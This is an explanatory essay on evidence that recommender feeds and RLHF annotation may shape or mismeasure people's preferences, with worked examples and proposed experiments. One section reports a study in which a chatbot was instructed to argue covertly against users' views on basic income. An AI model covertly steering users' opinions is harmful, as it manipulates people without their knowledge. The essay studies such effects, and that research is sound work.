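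Liu and colleagues scored attitudes from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and each of these experiments was large enough to reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04. Almost every difference in attitudes between people given the two menus was too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions were in the third experiment, where the slanted menu made conservatives more conservative by 0.03, and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. Insensitive measurement can't explain the lack of other effects, because the first video shifted moderates' attitudes by as much as two or three times the smallest reliably detectable shift.

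The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea that a site leads people to more and more extreme videos. Liu and colleagues had to construct such sequences themselves, because YouTube's own recommendations after an extreme video were slightly more moderate. People watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage, only some of which grew more extreme. The sequences that did so didn't produce substantial polarisation either.

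The choice of topics may partly explain why Burton and colleagues found more of an effect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that recommendations might have more effect on less prominent issues, where opinions are easier to change. Many Americans made up their minds about gun control long ago. By the same reasoning, a recommender may have more influence on someone new to jazz than on someone who has hated it for thirty years, but neither experiment tested that.

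### Covert and open persuasion by a chatbot

A chatbot can make arguments as well as select content. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks later, these participants' opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the eight weeks, then had a single conversation with one that argued openly against their view. Their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations.

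The researchers also calculated that the covert campaign would have shifted a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. The open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

Most participants received very little persuasion over the eight weeks. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it mentioned. Participants it tried to steer towards the policy averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, and those it tried to steer away averaged 1.8. After five weeks, only a third of participants had seen a mention, so the researchers added suggested topics and an economic news story to the site. The chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument.

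People who encountered the covert argument moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, far less than after the open one. The effect did not grow with the number of openings a person's habits gave the chatbot. Timing may partly explain why the covert argument had less effect, because people answered the final questions immediately after the open argument, while a covert mention could have been weeks old. Among participants who had given the chatbot an opening within the last day, the estimate for those who encountered the argument was 0.14. Velez and colleagues warn against reading this as a causal effect, because those participants may have differed in other ways.

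Some of the 21 points may also reflect changed answers rather than changed preferences. Participants answered the same questions just before and just after the open conversation, and they could generally tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Someone who had heard a good argument might move her answer one notch to acknowledge it. If that moved her answer from support for the payment to neutral, the calculation counted it as a lost vote.

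Another experiment on the same site suggests that some of these changes last. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a more positive account than it gave the others. Attitudes among those given the more positive account became more favourable by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.101.

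A recommender selects what a person sees whenever she opens the app, so it doesn't have to wait for a chance to influence her. The small covert effect is therefore more reassuring about chatbots than about feeds. The effect was also on opinions about a policy, rather than on what people enjoy.

### Turning personalisation down and up

Two field studies changed the amount of personalisation in real apps. *For you vs. for everyone* (2025) followed 88 TikTok users for a week with their normal feed and then a week with a less personalised one. In the second week they used TikTok less often and for less time, reported better self-regulation, and enjoyed it less. Everyone had the normal feed first, so part of the change might have come from something else, such as tiring of recording their use every day.

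Users would enjoy a less personalised feed less whether their normal feed had learned what they liked or had shaped their tastes over the past two years. Comparing one week with the next can't separate these explanations, because tastes shaped by the feed probably wouldn't fade in a week without it.

*The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* reports a randomised trial with 7,750 students on Freadom, an app that helps Indian children learn English. Personalising one section increased engagement with that section by 60% and with the whole app by 14%. If the section originally accounted for 23% of all use, its own growth would produce the whole 14%, so the app-wide increase doesn't show that children had begun to like the rest of the app more.

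The researchers then estimated the effect over five months of normal operation by comparing students on either side of an eligibility threshold. For students who received personalisation, the effect was 2.5 times as large as in the trial. The children may have developed an appetite for reading, but the recommendations may also have improved as the system collected more data, or students near the threshold may have responded unusually well. More reading could mean that a child has come to love animal stories, or that the child always loved them and can now find them.

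### What happens over months and years

People often make much larger claims about recommenders than these results support. Liu and colleagues cite the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who argued in 2018 that YouTube was radicalising billions of people. Their experiments make it unlikely that a typical session has a large effect on most viewers' opinions about the two issues they tested. They also mention a longer experiment with over 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but did not detectably change their attitudes. But Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure, effects on small groups of vulnerable users, or effects of YouTube's recommendations before it changed its system in 2019.

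Small effects could add up, depending on how long they last. Suppose an evening's recommendations move someone by 0.005 on Liu and colleagues' scale, far too little for their experiments to detect. If she has one such evening a week and the effects never fade, she will move by 0.26 in a year, about a quarter of the distance from the most liberal position to the most conservative. About 60% of the effect of the social media conversations remained after three weeks. If the effects of recommendations fade at the same rate, her total shift will level off at about 0.03.

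Neither total is a forecast, because the 0.005 is invented, the rate of fading comes from one experiment on a different subject, and a person may resist more as she moves further from where she started. She may also begin to seek out similar videos herself, which could make the effects grow instead of fade. Still, the calculation shows why a null result from a 23-minute session is compatible with either a large change over a year or almost none.

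There is even less evidence about changes in taste. Pappalardo and colleagues list nine outcomes that researchers have studied, including the diversity of what people consume, how much they consume, and polarisation, but lasting change in what a person enjoys is not one of them. The closest is radicalisation, which covers only movement towards an extreme. Viewing records are a poor substitute for a direct measure of taste, partly because they depend on which items the system offers and partly because some users choose items to steer later recommendations, which is called strategic feedback.

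The companies that run the large recommenders can best fill this gap because they can randomly assign different recommendations and follow the same people for years. Pappalardo and colleagues note that these companies already use experiments to increase engagement. But engagement can rise either because a system has got better at finding what people like or because it has changed what they like, so the companies would also have to ask people about their preferences.

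## Allowing for the effect of asking

Asking people what they prefer can affect their answers, even though it seems simpler than inferring their preferences from clicks. Suppose the runner's app asks which of two runs she liked better, and a week later asks her to score each out of ten. If the scores reverse her earlier choice, she may have changed her mind, or she may have had no preference until the app asked for one.

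### Choosing and pricing

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described the classic case in 1971, using bets. In an invented example, a safe bet gives a 90% chance of winning $10 and a long shot gives a 10% chance of winning $90, so each is worth $9 on average. A woman takes the safe bet when a researcher asks her to choose, but when asked to put a price on each, she says $8.50 for the safe bet and $15 for the long shot.

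If she acted on all of these answers, she would lose money. A dealer could sell her the long shot for $15, let her swap it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and then buy the safe bet from her for $8.50. She would be $6.50 poorer and hold no bet.

The usual explanation is that people who name a price start from the prize, because both are in dollars, and don't adjust enough for the odds. People who choose between the bets focus more on the chance of winning. An engineer who fitted scores to one person's choices would rank the safe bet higher, and one who used that person's prices would rank the long shot higher.

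In 1995 Slovic argued that people often construct preferences from whatever considerations come to mind. *Constructive Alignment* concludes that asking people about their preferences affects how those preferences form. It cites research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. An annotator with no strong view about kindness in chatbots might therefore start to develop one by picking the kinder of two answers.

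### Noisy answers or no settled preference

The rival view is that people have stable preferences and report them with some noise, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. On this view, an annotator who picks answer A three times out of four mildly prefers it, and more data will show how strong the preference is. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that this is often reasonable, particularly when one answer is clearly better, but doubt that it works for contested questions about values.

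One way to decide between the two views is to change the wording of the question. Suppose annotators pick A 75% of the time overall. If they do so under each of two equivalent wordings, noise can explain the result. If they pick A 90% of the time under one wording and 60% under the other, noise alone can't, even though the pooled answers would still show 75%. Occasional slips can't explain the bets either. When someone usually chooses the safe bet but usually puts a higher price on the long shot, the slips would have to outnumber the correct answers in one of the two tasks.

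It also helps to check whether a person's answer predicts what she later does, whether it fits her answers to related questions, and whether she still gives it when she could say "don't know". The simplest test is to ask the same question again. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions had little relation to their earlier answers.

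Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar problems in two datasets of human ratings. In one of them, PRISM, some annotators had rated exactly the same exchange more than once. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 repeats in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, and judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of them and had constructed one on the spot in 14. But they had selected these cases for being inconsistent, and sorted them partly by judging whether the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference. Since the question hadn't changed, all 44 cases are also consistent with the view that such differences are noise.

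The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request worded differently. If one wording drew higher ratings on average, that would count against noise, but the size of these gaps alone doesn't show whether it did.

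A better argument against simple noise is that the errors didn't cancel out. Annotators with below-average consistency rated the requests about 13 points less harmful than the others did, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in ratings may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Engineers have good reason to check their data for unstable answers, but these results don't show how many of those answers had no preference behind them.

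### Getting people to answer as the model assumes

If people's answers don't fit the model, an engineer can change the model or try to change the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the second approach, using the driving game described earlier. They taught people how many points each event was worth, then asked them to compare pairs of short routes. Because the researchers had set the points, they could check the answers against a known reward function.

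They mainly studied two rules that people might use. Partial return is the total number of points collected along the part of the route on display. Regret is the number of points that the driver's decisions have cost her, compared with the best possible driving. In a game without chance,

regret = best total from the start − (points so far + best total from where the route stops)

Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal, it can collect each coin only once, and there are no coins on the way. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each move loses one, so the best possible total is 50 − 5 = 45.

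On one route, the vehicle drives three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins. Its partial return is −3 + 2 = −1. It is now eight moves from the goal, so it can still earn 42, and its regret is 45 − (−1 + 42) = 4. On the other route, it drives three moves towards the goal. Its partial return is −3, but it can still earn 48, so its regret is 0.

With the logistic formula, partial return predicts that someone will pick the coin route 88% of the time, and regret predicts that she will pick the direct route 98% of the time. If she judges by regret and the engineer assumes partial return, he will conclude that coins have negative value. This is the same type of error as the negative coefficient on the runner's pace.

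The researchers tried three interventions, each time assigning people at random to a comparison group or to a group that they steered towards one of the rules:

- They displayed each route's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use it.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice comparisons with feedback.
- They changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had better immediate outcomes (for partial return) or reflected better decision-making (for regret).

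The table gives the percentage of answers that matched each rule, first in the comparison group and then in the group steered towards that rule.

| Intervention | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantities | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then comparisons in a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
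| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the quantities worked well, but it isn't practical for ordinary RLHF, because calculating them requires the reward function that the engineer is trying to learn from the answers.

Training also worked for both rules in the original game. The researchers then trained other people in that game and asked them to compare routes in a spaceship game with different points. Only the training in partial return carried over. The researchers suspect fatigue, because people who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate. There was also less room for improvement, since the comparison group's choices already matched regret 73% of the time.

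Rewording the question helped with partial return but had no clear effect for regret. In a version of the game with tunnels that came out at random places, ten people per group answered one of two reworded questions. Neither question significantly increased agreement with the rule it was meant to encourage, and one moved answers towards the other rule. Anyone who rewords a question to get better data should check how the new wording changes the answers.

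Better answers matter only if they lead to a better reward model. In most experiments, models fitted to the steered answers produced near-optimal driving more often than models fitted to the comparison group's answers. The clearest exception was training in partial return, where the fitted models often produced bad driving. The researchers think the data contained too few comparisons in which one route reached the goal early. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this type improved the results.

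The small group size, nine or ten people, is a weakness. Each person gave about 50 answers, and the significance tests treat those answers as independent, so a few unusual people could influence the results more than the tests allow for. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people in the main rewording experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention.

### Whether only the answers changed

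Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people expressed their preferences and not the underlying reward, but they didn't test this. Their survey after the comparisons checked whether people understood the game's rules, and someone could still understand the rules after coming to care about different things.

Within the experiment, the claim is still plausible. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained in partial return rated that rule only 4.2 on average, yet three-quarters of their answers matched it. They seem to have been following instructions. The researchers had also changed the question for this group to "which path has the highest score so far?", which a person can answer correctly without liking the path.

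But the game is poorly suited to detecting changes in what people want, because the researchers assigned the points and few people have strong feelings about coins on a grid. An annotator who compares answers about grief or politics already cares about the subject. If she spends months following an instruction to prefer short answers, she might start to find long ones tedious outside work too, as some of Nguyen's examples of value capture would suggest. To test this, a company could train randomly chosen annotators to apply a rule, wait several weeks, make clear that the rule no longer applies, and then ask them and a comparison group an open question.

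The spaceship game shows that people can apply a way of judging beyond the task in which they learned it. But the researchers intended this, and people may have assumed that they should keep using the rule. Experiments on people who knew they were training an AI are better evidence of a change that outlasts its purpose.

### Answering in order to teach the system

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. The researchers told some people that their decisions would train an AI they would face in a later session. These people rejected unfair offers ($1 to $3) more often than people who had heard nothing about training.

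Participants might have been trying to get better offers for themselves later. In a second experiment, the researchers told one group that only other people would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to face it themselves. Rejecting an offer cost at most 15 cents in bonus pay, so the result may not hold when fairness costs more.

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Treiman and colleagues invited people back and told them that their answers would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI before kept rejecting more unfair offers, which the researchers interpret as a habit. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a university news article, Kool says that they didn't ask about motives, and that the experiment may have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers.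 It is unclear whether people came to care more about fairness, but the change continued after they stopped training an AI, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues can't assume that the effects of their training would end with the session.

Telling people that their answers will train an AI affects some of them more than others. *Opting In?* (Treiman et al., 2026) reports that most people agreed to the training, but most chose not to read how the AI would use their answers. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. The people who chose to read may already have cared more about fairness. Either way, a company that pools the two groups is mixing different kinds of answers.

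Whether this makes the data worse depends on what the company wants from its annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for annotators, who may extend the designers' own judgements, provide evidence, or exercise authority over how the system should behave. Someone who rejects a $3 offer only to teach an AI to be fair gives misleading evidence of what she would accept in ordinary life, but her answer may be what the company needs if it has asked her to decide how an AI should behave.

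### RLHF as a survey

Survey researchers have long dealt with such problems. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly a survey, because companies collect and combine human judgements, and partly content moderation, because those judgements determine what a chatbot may say. They studied OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and current RLHF practice, focusing on how companies select and instruct raters.

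D'Alonzo and colleagues find that RLHF falls short of survey standards in several ways. One is construct validity, or whether a question measures what it is supposed to. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, they may disagree about an answer even if they value the same things. Survey researchers also have to say whom their respondents represent, and a few hundred contractors don't automatically represent a chatbot's users. D'Alonzo and colleagues also object that companies filter out or average away disagreement, and disclose too little for outsiders to judge the results.

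A survey researcher tries not to lead respondents, while a content moderator needs everyone to apply the same policy. Training annotators in a rule, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did, is reasonable for moderation, but in a survey of what people want it would lead the respondents. A company can both moderate content and survey the public, but it shouldn't train annotators to follow its policy and then cite their agreement as evidence that the public supports it.

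### Collecting answers that someone can check

A team that collects preferences can build some of these tests into its ordinary work by assigning two wordings at random, swapping the order of the answers, and having some annotators choose while others rate. If 800 people each make one choice, half of them under each wording, chance alone would produce a gap of 10 percentage points or more only about once in 200 times. If the team finds a gap that large, it should decide which wording measures what it wants to know before pooling the two sets of choices.

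To see how stable the answers are, the team should ask some questions again a few days later, repeating some word for word and rewording others. If 10% of people change their answer when the question is identical and 25% change it when the question is reworded, the wording probably accounts for much of the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeats would be useful. They haven't shown that removing inconsistent annotators makes a better reward model, so a team that removes them should also fit a model that includes them. Repeats won't reveal an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting, so the team also has to ask some annotators to explain their choices.

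With each answer, the team should record the exact question, the order of the options, any scores or labels on the screen, the version of the instructions, and the date. It should also record what it told the annotator about how it would use her answers, and whether she opened that explanation. Without these records, nobody will be able to tell whether a shift in ratings came from a change in people or in the interface.

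Annotators also need a way to say "not sure", separate from "equally good". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offered "can't tell" but excluded those answers from the analysis. In the training experiment, the comparison group chose "can't tell" for 27 of 500 comparisons, and people trained in partial return for only 3. The partial return rule made the questions easier to answer, even though people only partly agreed with it. A team that keeps these answers can see which questions people have no settled view on and avoid training a reward model to be confident about them.

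## Testing whether a system is changing its users' preferences

Suppose the running company finds that its users took the fast route on 50% of mornings in January and 55% in June. It can't tell from the log whether the app has made them care more about pace. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) lists three possibilities when a system keeps retraining on its users' behaviour: the system has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

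In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) divide the possibilities more finely. A system's decision can change the person, or only the data that describe her. It can also change who stays on the platform, which examples the model trains on, or the outcome the model is meant to predict. Several of these can happen at once. Pagan and colleagues add that researchers often write as if the person had changed when they mean only that her data have.

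For a designer, the main explanations and tests are these:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| The system changed what people want | The shift also appears outside the product, among people with no reason to steer it | Show the feature to a random half of new users and compare their choices elsewhere |
| Strategic feedback | The shift appears where people think the system is learning from them | Tell a random half that their choices train the system |
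| Preference discovery | People who haven't had the experience like it soon after they try it | Give the comparison group a fair sample at the end |
| Anchored answers | Ratings move towards a number on the screen, but later choices made without it don't | Hide the number from a random half |
| A changed mix of users | The average moves, but few individuals do | Follow everyone who joined in the same month, including those who leave |
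| Data shaped by the system's selection | People take more of whatever the system offers more often, but accept it at the same rate | Make a small share of suggestions at random |
| Ordinary drift or unstable answers | People who never saw the feature change just as much | Keep a comparison group and repeat some questions |

### Users who left and routes the app rarely offered

The easiest check is whether the June users are the same people as the January users. For example, 1,000 runners might join, half of whom take the fast route on 80% of mornings and half on 20%, for an average of 50%. If 300 of the runners who prefer the scenic route get bored with the app and leave, the average among the remaining 700 is 63%, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

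Pagan and colleagues simulated an extreme version in which the platform recommended an item only to users it expected to be interested, everyone else left, and the newcomers resembled existing users. After 10,000 steps, the less interested of two groups had shrunk from 504 of the 1,000 users to 89. Real users don't all leave after one bad recommendation, but a company that looks only at current users could still mistake departures for a change in taste.

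The app's own suggestions can mislead in a similar way. Suppose it suggests a flat road on 90 mornings and a hilly one on 10, and a runner accepts 70% of each and doesn't run on the other mornings. Her log will contain 63 flat runs and 7 hilly ones. A model trained on her runs would score flat roads far above hilly ones, though her equal acceptance rates show no preference.

To check this, the company can pick the route at random on, say, one morning in twenty, and compare acceptance rates on those mornings only. It has to record each offer and how likely it was to be made.

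### Answers that change anyway

Some users' preferences would have changed without the system. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much people's answers vary when nobody is trying to influence them. The researchers asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, and analysed the answers of 404 people who had completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them.

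On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison about 6% to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favoured one patient, and less so when the details were more evenly balanced. People who took more details into account were also less consistent.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). One standard method's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable than for the 147 whose answers and models were both stable. In three of four comparisons, its predictions for the unstable group also got worse as time passed after training.

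No app showed these people a score or chose what they saw next, so a model that gets worse over time is not evidence that a product has changed anyone. The sessions may have affected them, though. About half the participants were in groups that came to rely on fewer details, either because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that you can't tell which from choices alone, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

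An auditor can separate slips in answering from drift in preferences by repeating a question within one session and again some weeks later. If each answer to a yes-or-no question has a 10% chance of being a slip, two answers will disagree 18% of the time even when the preference hasn't changed. If answers a month apart disagree 25% of the time, the extra 7 percentage points suggest drift.

### Users who steer the system

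In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested for strategic feedback with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. The player picked every song at random, so the groups differed only in what the researchers told them.

Before the second of two five-minute sessions, one group read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, another read that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and a third got no such information. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, about 80% more than the second group's 6.4. Separately, the researchers told half of all participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the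 general population's taste. Those expecting recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs on average. They also spent less time on each song, apparently so that they could give feedback on more of them.

A person who reads that the algorithm uses likes may press the button because they take this as an instruction. Cen and colleagues reply that the group who read about listening time used the buttons on 3.0 fewer songs than the group with no information, though nobody had mentioned buttons to either. But if people were trying to shape their future recommendations, the information should have mattered most to those expecting recommendations, and the researchers found no clear sign of that. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that beliefs about an algorithm change behaviour than that people were planning ahead. The first finding is already a problem for an auditor, because a sentence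 on the screen changed the logged behaviour within minutes for reasons unrelated to the songs.

Some participants described planning ahead. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. Others said they withheld likes from songs they enjoyed so that similar ones wouldn't fill their feeds. About 47% reported steering algorithms in everyday life, but that figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied a lot across ten attempts.

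A company could easily misread such behaviour. If a new algorithm gets more likes than the old one, users may prefer its choices or may be working harder to correct them.

### Finding out what one likes

A person's choices can also shift because she has learned something about herself. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer whose tastes never change but who has to work them out from experience. She does this as a statistician would, by least squares:

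b = (X′X)⁻¹ X′(u − a)

Each row of X lists the ingredients of one experience, u lists how much she enjoyed each experience, a is her baseline enjoyment, and b is her estimate of what each ingredient is worth to her.

Suppose that flat ground is really worth 1 to the runner and the canal 4, and that all her flat runs have been beside the canal. Each run is worth 5 above her baseline, but she can't tell how much of that to credit to the canal. (In the formula, X′X has no inverse.) She guesses 3 for flat ground and 2 for the canal. On her next canal run she expects 5 and gets 5, so she learns nothing, and more canal runs wouldn't help. Then she runs on a flat road through an industrial estate, and that run is worth only 1 above her baseline. She now realises that flat ground is worth 1 and the canal 4. Both of her ratings have changed, including the one for the canal, which she didn't visit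 that day, but her tastes have stayed the same.

In the model, a provider that doesn't know the consumer's tastes slows this learning most effectively by offering more of the combinations that already dominate her experience. It speeds learning up by breaking those combinations apart. The result is theoretical, so it shows that fixed tastes can produce shifting ratings but not how often they do.

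A field experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site, comes closer to measuring what people learn. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) took the 750 films with the highest predicted ratings for each of more than 1,000 users and divided those films at random into three groups. The site could recommend films in the first group. It asked users what they expected of some films in the first and second groups, which at least brought those films to mind, and it did neither for the third group. Over six months, users watched about 1.2% of the films in the third group. Asking about a film raised that rate by 0.2 percentage points, while recommending it raised the rate by 1.8.

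Recommendations also made people more certain about films they had known little about, and moved their expectations towards the site's predicted rating. Aridor and colleagues interpret this as people learning about the films. Some of the shift could be anchoring, since the site displayed its prediction. But users were also much more likely to open a film's details page if it was recommended, and the expectations of those who did shifted more.

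Expectations are useful to an auditor because a company can record them before the experience. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes how to collect them, including how to choose which unseen films to ask about. A user who loves a film she expected to dislike may have discovered a taste she already had. If she then watches ten such films and likes each more than the last, she may be developing a new taste or learning to follow the genre.

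Asking a comparison group to try the same thing helps to show whether a system changed its users' preferences or helped them discover what they already liked. Suppose one group of runners has had hilly suggestions for six months and now likes hills. If runners in the comparison group like hills just as much after two or three hilly runs, discovery is the better explanation, though it isn't certain because some tastes form quickly.

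### A sleep-reminder campaign

In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to encourage people to go to bed, with short clips in which 28 celebrities reminded viewers that it was late. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised these clips in the rankings for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, until each had received one. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, the first group's late-night use of the app was 14.75% higher and their overall use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks later, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher, though the difference in overall use had faded after the sixth week.

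Luo and colleagues argue that the algorithm had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The reminder gave those users something to respond to, the algorithm updated, and their feeds improved. On this account, the algorithm learned more about the users' tastes, but the tastes themselves did not change.

The platform began to recommend more videos from categories that viewers of celebrity videos had also tended to watch. But users also became more likely to watch what it recommended in almost every category, whether related to celebrities or not. Luo and colleagues think the algorithm had become better at choosing videos within each category. Users might instead have grown fonder of the app. As evidence against this, the researchers note that live-stream viewing, which the feed's algorithm doesn't control, stayed the same. But a person can get keener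 on short videos without wanting live streams, and the researchers accept that they can't fully exclude this kind of change.

Some of the details fit their account poorly. Celebrity entertainment started at 2.03% of recommendations and gained only about 0.03 percentage points during the campaign. Games and astrology gained more in relative terms. The researchers report that the effect on celebrity recommendations was largest for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, as their theory predicts, but the differences between groups are too small to distinguish from chance.

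Habit could also explain the lasting effect, which was mostly at night. Someone who stayed up until 2 a.m. during the campaign may well be awake at 2 a.m. the following week. The algorithm could also have changed mainly what it showed at night, because it takes the time of day into account. Luo and colleagues' formal model can't be used to choose between these explanations, because it assumes that tastes are fixed.

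The effect is also surprisingly large. About 18.5% of the first group saw a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the second. If those extra viewers account for the whole difference, a clip of under thirty seconds increased their late-night use by an amount equal to 93% of the average user's late-night use. A short message is unlikely to do that by itself. This is evidence for some kind of feedback through the feed, but it's also a good reason to repeat the experiment.

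The platform could have tested the explanation by giving half of each group the updated system after the campaign and the other half the old one, with every user's profile as it stood before the campaign. Suppose people who never got a boosted clip watch for 60 minutes a week on the old system, and people who did get one watch for 66 on the updated system. If those in the second group who get the old system back drop to 60, the feed was responsible for the difference. If they stay at 66, the users had changed, through habit, discovery or a new taste. Without such a test, the study is fairly good evidence that the feed changed but much weaker evidence that the users didn't.

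### A test for the running app

The running company can combine several of these checks in one experiment. It should use new customers, since existing ones have been looking at their pace for months. At the start, it should ask the new customers what they like about running.

It then makes two random assignments. The first determines whether the app shows a runner her pace or only records it. The second determines whether the app tells her that her choices will train its route suggestions or that they won't. Both statements have to be true, so the company must leave out of training the data from runners who are told their choices won't be used. All four groups should get their suggestions from the same fixed rule. If the app adapted to each runner, the groups would soon be offered different routes as well as seeing different screens.

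After ten weeks, the company measures choices off the platform. An independent race organiser offers every participant a free place at one of two events, a timed run on a track or an untimed run along the canal. The offer also goes to people who have deleted the app, and the organiser doesn't pass anyone's choice back to the company. Invented results might look like this:

| Group | Takes the fast route in the app | Chooses the timed event |
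|---|---|---|
| Pace shown, choices train the app | 62% | 55% |
| Pace shown, choices don't train the app | 55% | 55% |
| Pace hidden, choices train the app | 57% | 50% |
| Pace hidden, choices don't train the app | 50% | 50% |

Telling people that their choices train the app adds 7 points inside the app and none outside, as we would expect from strategic feedback. Showing runners their pace adds 5 points in both places, so it has changed something about them that also affects what they do outside the app. If the 5 points had appeared only in the app, the company would have no good evidence of a changed preference.

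The test also has to include what the app doesn't record. The company could ask each runner how much slower a run she would accept to take the canal path, and compare her answer with the one she gave at the start. If it has dropped from 30 seconds per kilometre to 10, she now values scenery less relative to pace. The company should also ask her to describe her last run in her own words before any question mentions speed.

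The company then hides pace from everyone for a month, and the organiser offers a second pair of events. If the 5-point difference disappears, pace probably mattered only while it was visible, though Etkin's results suggest that the runners may not have fully returned to how they were before. If the difference remains, it may be only habit, as Treiman and colleagues concluded about the people who had trained an AI. An unfamiliar choice, such as which of two running holidays to book, is a better test than the usual morning route because runners can rely less on habit.

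Finally, the runners who haven't seen their pace get to see it for a week or two. If they catch up with the others almost at once, many of them may have been competitive all along.

### How many runners the test needs

Suppose the company wants to detect a rise from 50% to 55% in the share choosing the timed event. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of finding this one if it exists (80% power). These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

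n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.55, the required sample size is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group. Detecting a 10-point rise would take about 385 per group, and a 2-point rise about 9,800.

The company compares everyone who saw pace with everyone who didn't, so it needs about 3,120 runners, or 780 in each of the four groups. This works if showing pace has about the same effect whether or not runners think they are training the app. To detect a 5-point difference between those two effects, the company would need about four times as many, roughly 12,500.

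Unstable answers further increase the number of people needed. If 10% of choices are slips in a random direction, a true rise from 50% to 55% will look like a rise from 50% to 54%, and each group will need about 2,440 people. The company also has to allow for dropouts. If 30% of runners ignore the organiser's offer, it has to start with about 2,230 per group to end up with 1,560. It should also check which runners ignored the offer, because if seeing their pace drives scenery lovers away, those who remain will look keener on speed for the same reason as in the example of the 300 who left.

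The formula counts people, not choices, so a thousand mornings from ten runners are no substitute for a thousand runners.

### Monitoring after launch

Ten weeks may be too short for preferences to change much, so after launch the company should hide the pace figure from a random held-out group of users for a year or more. If there are hundreds of thousands of other users, a held-out group of about 800 is enough to detect a 5-point difference with the same power.

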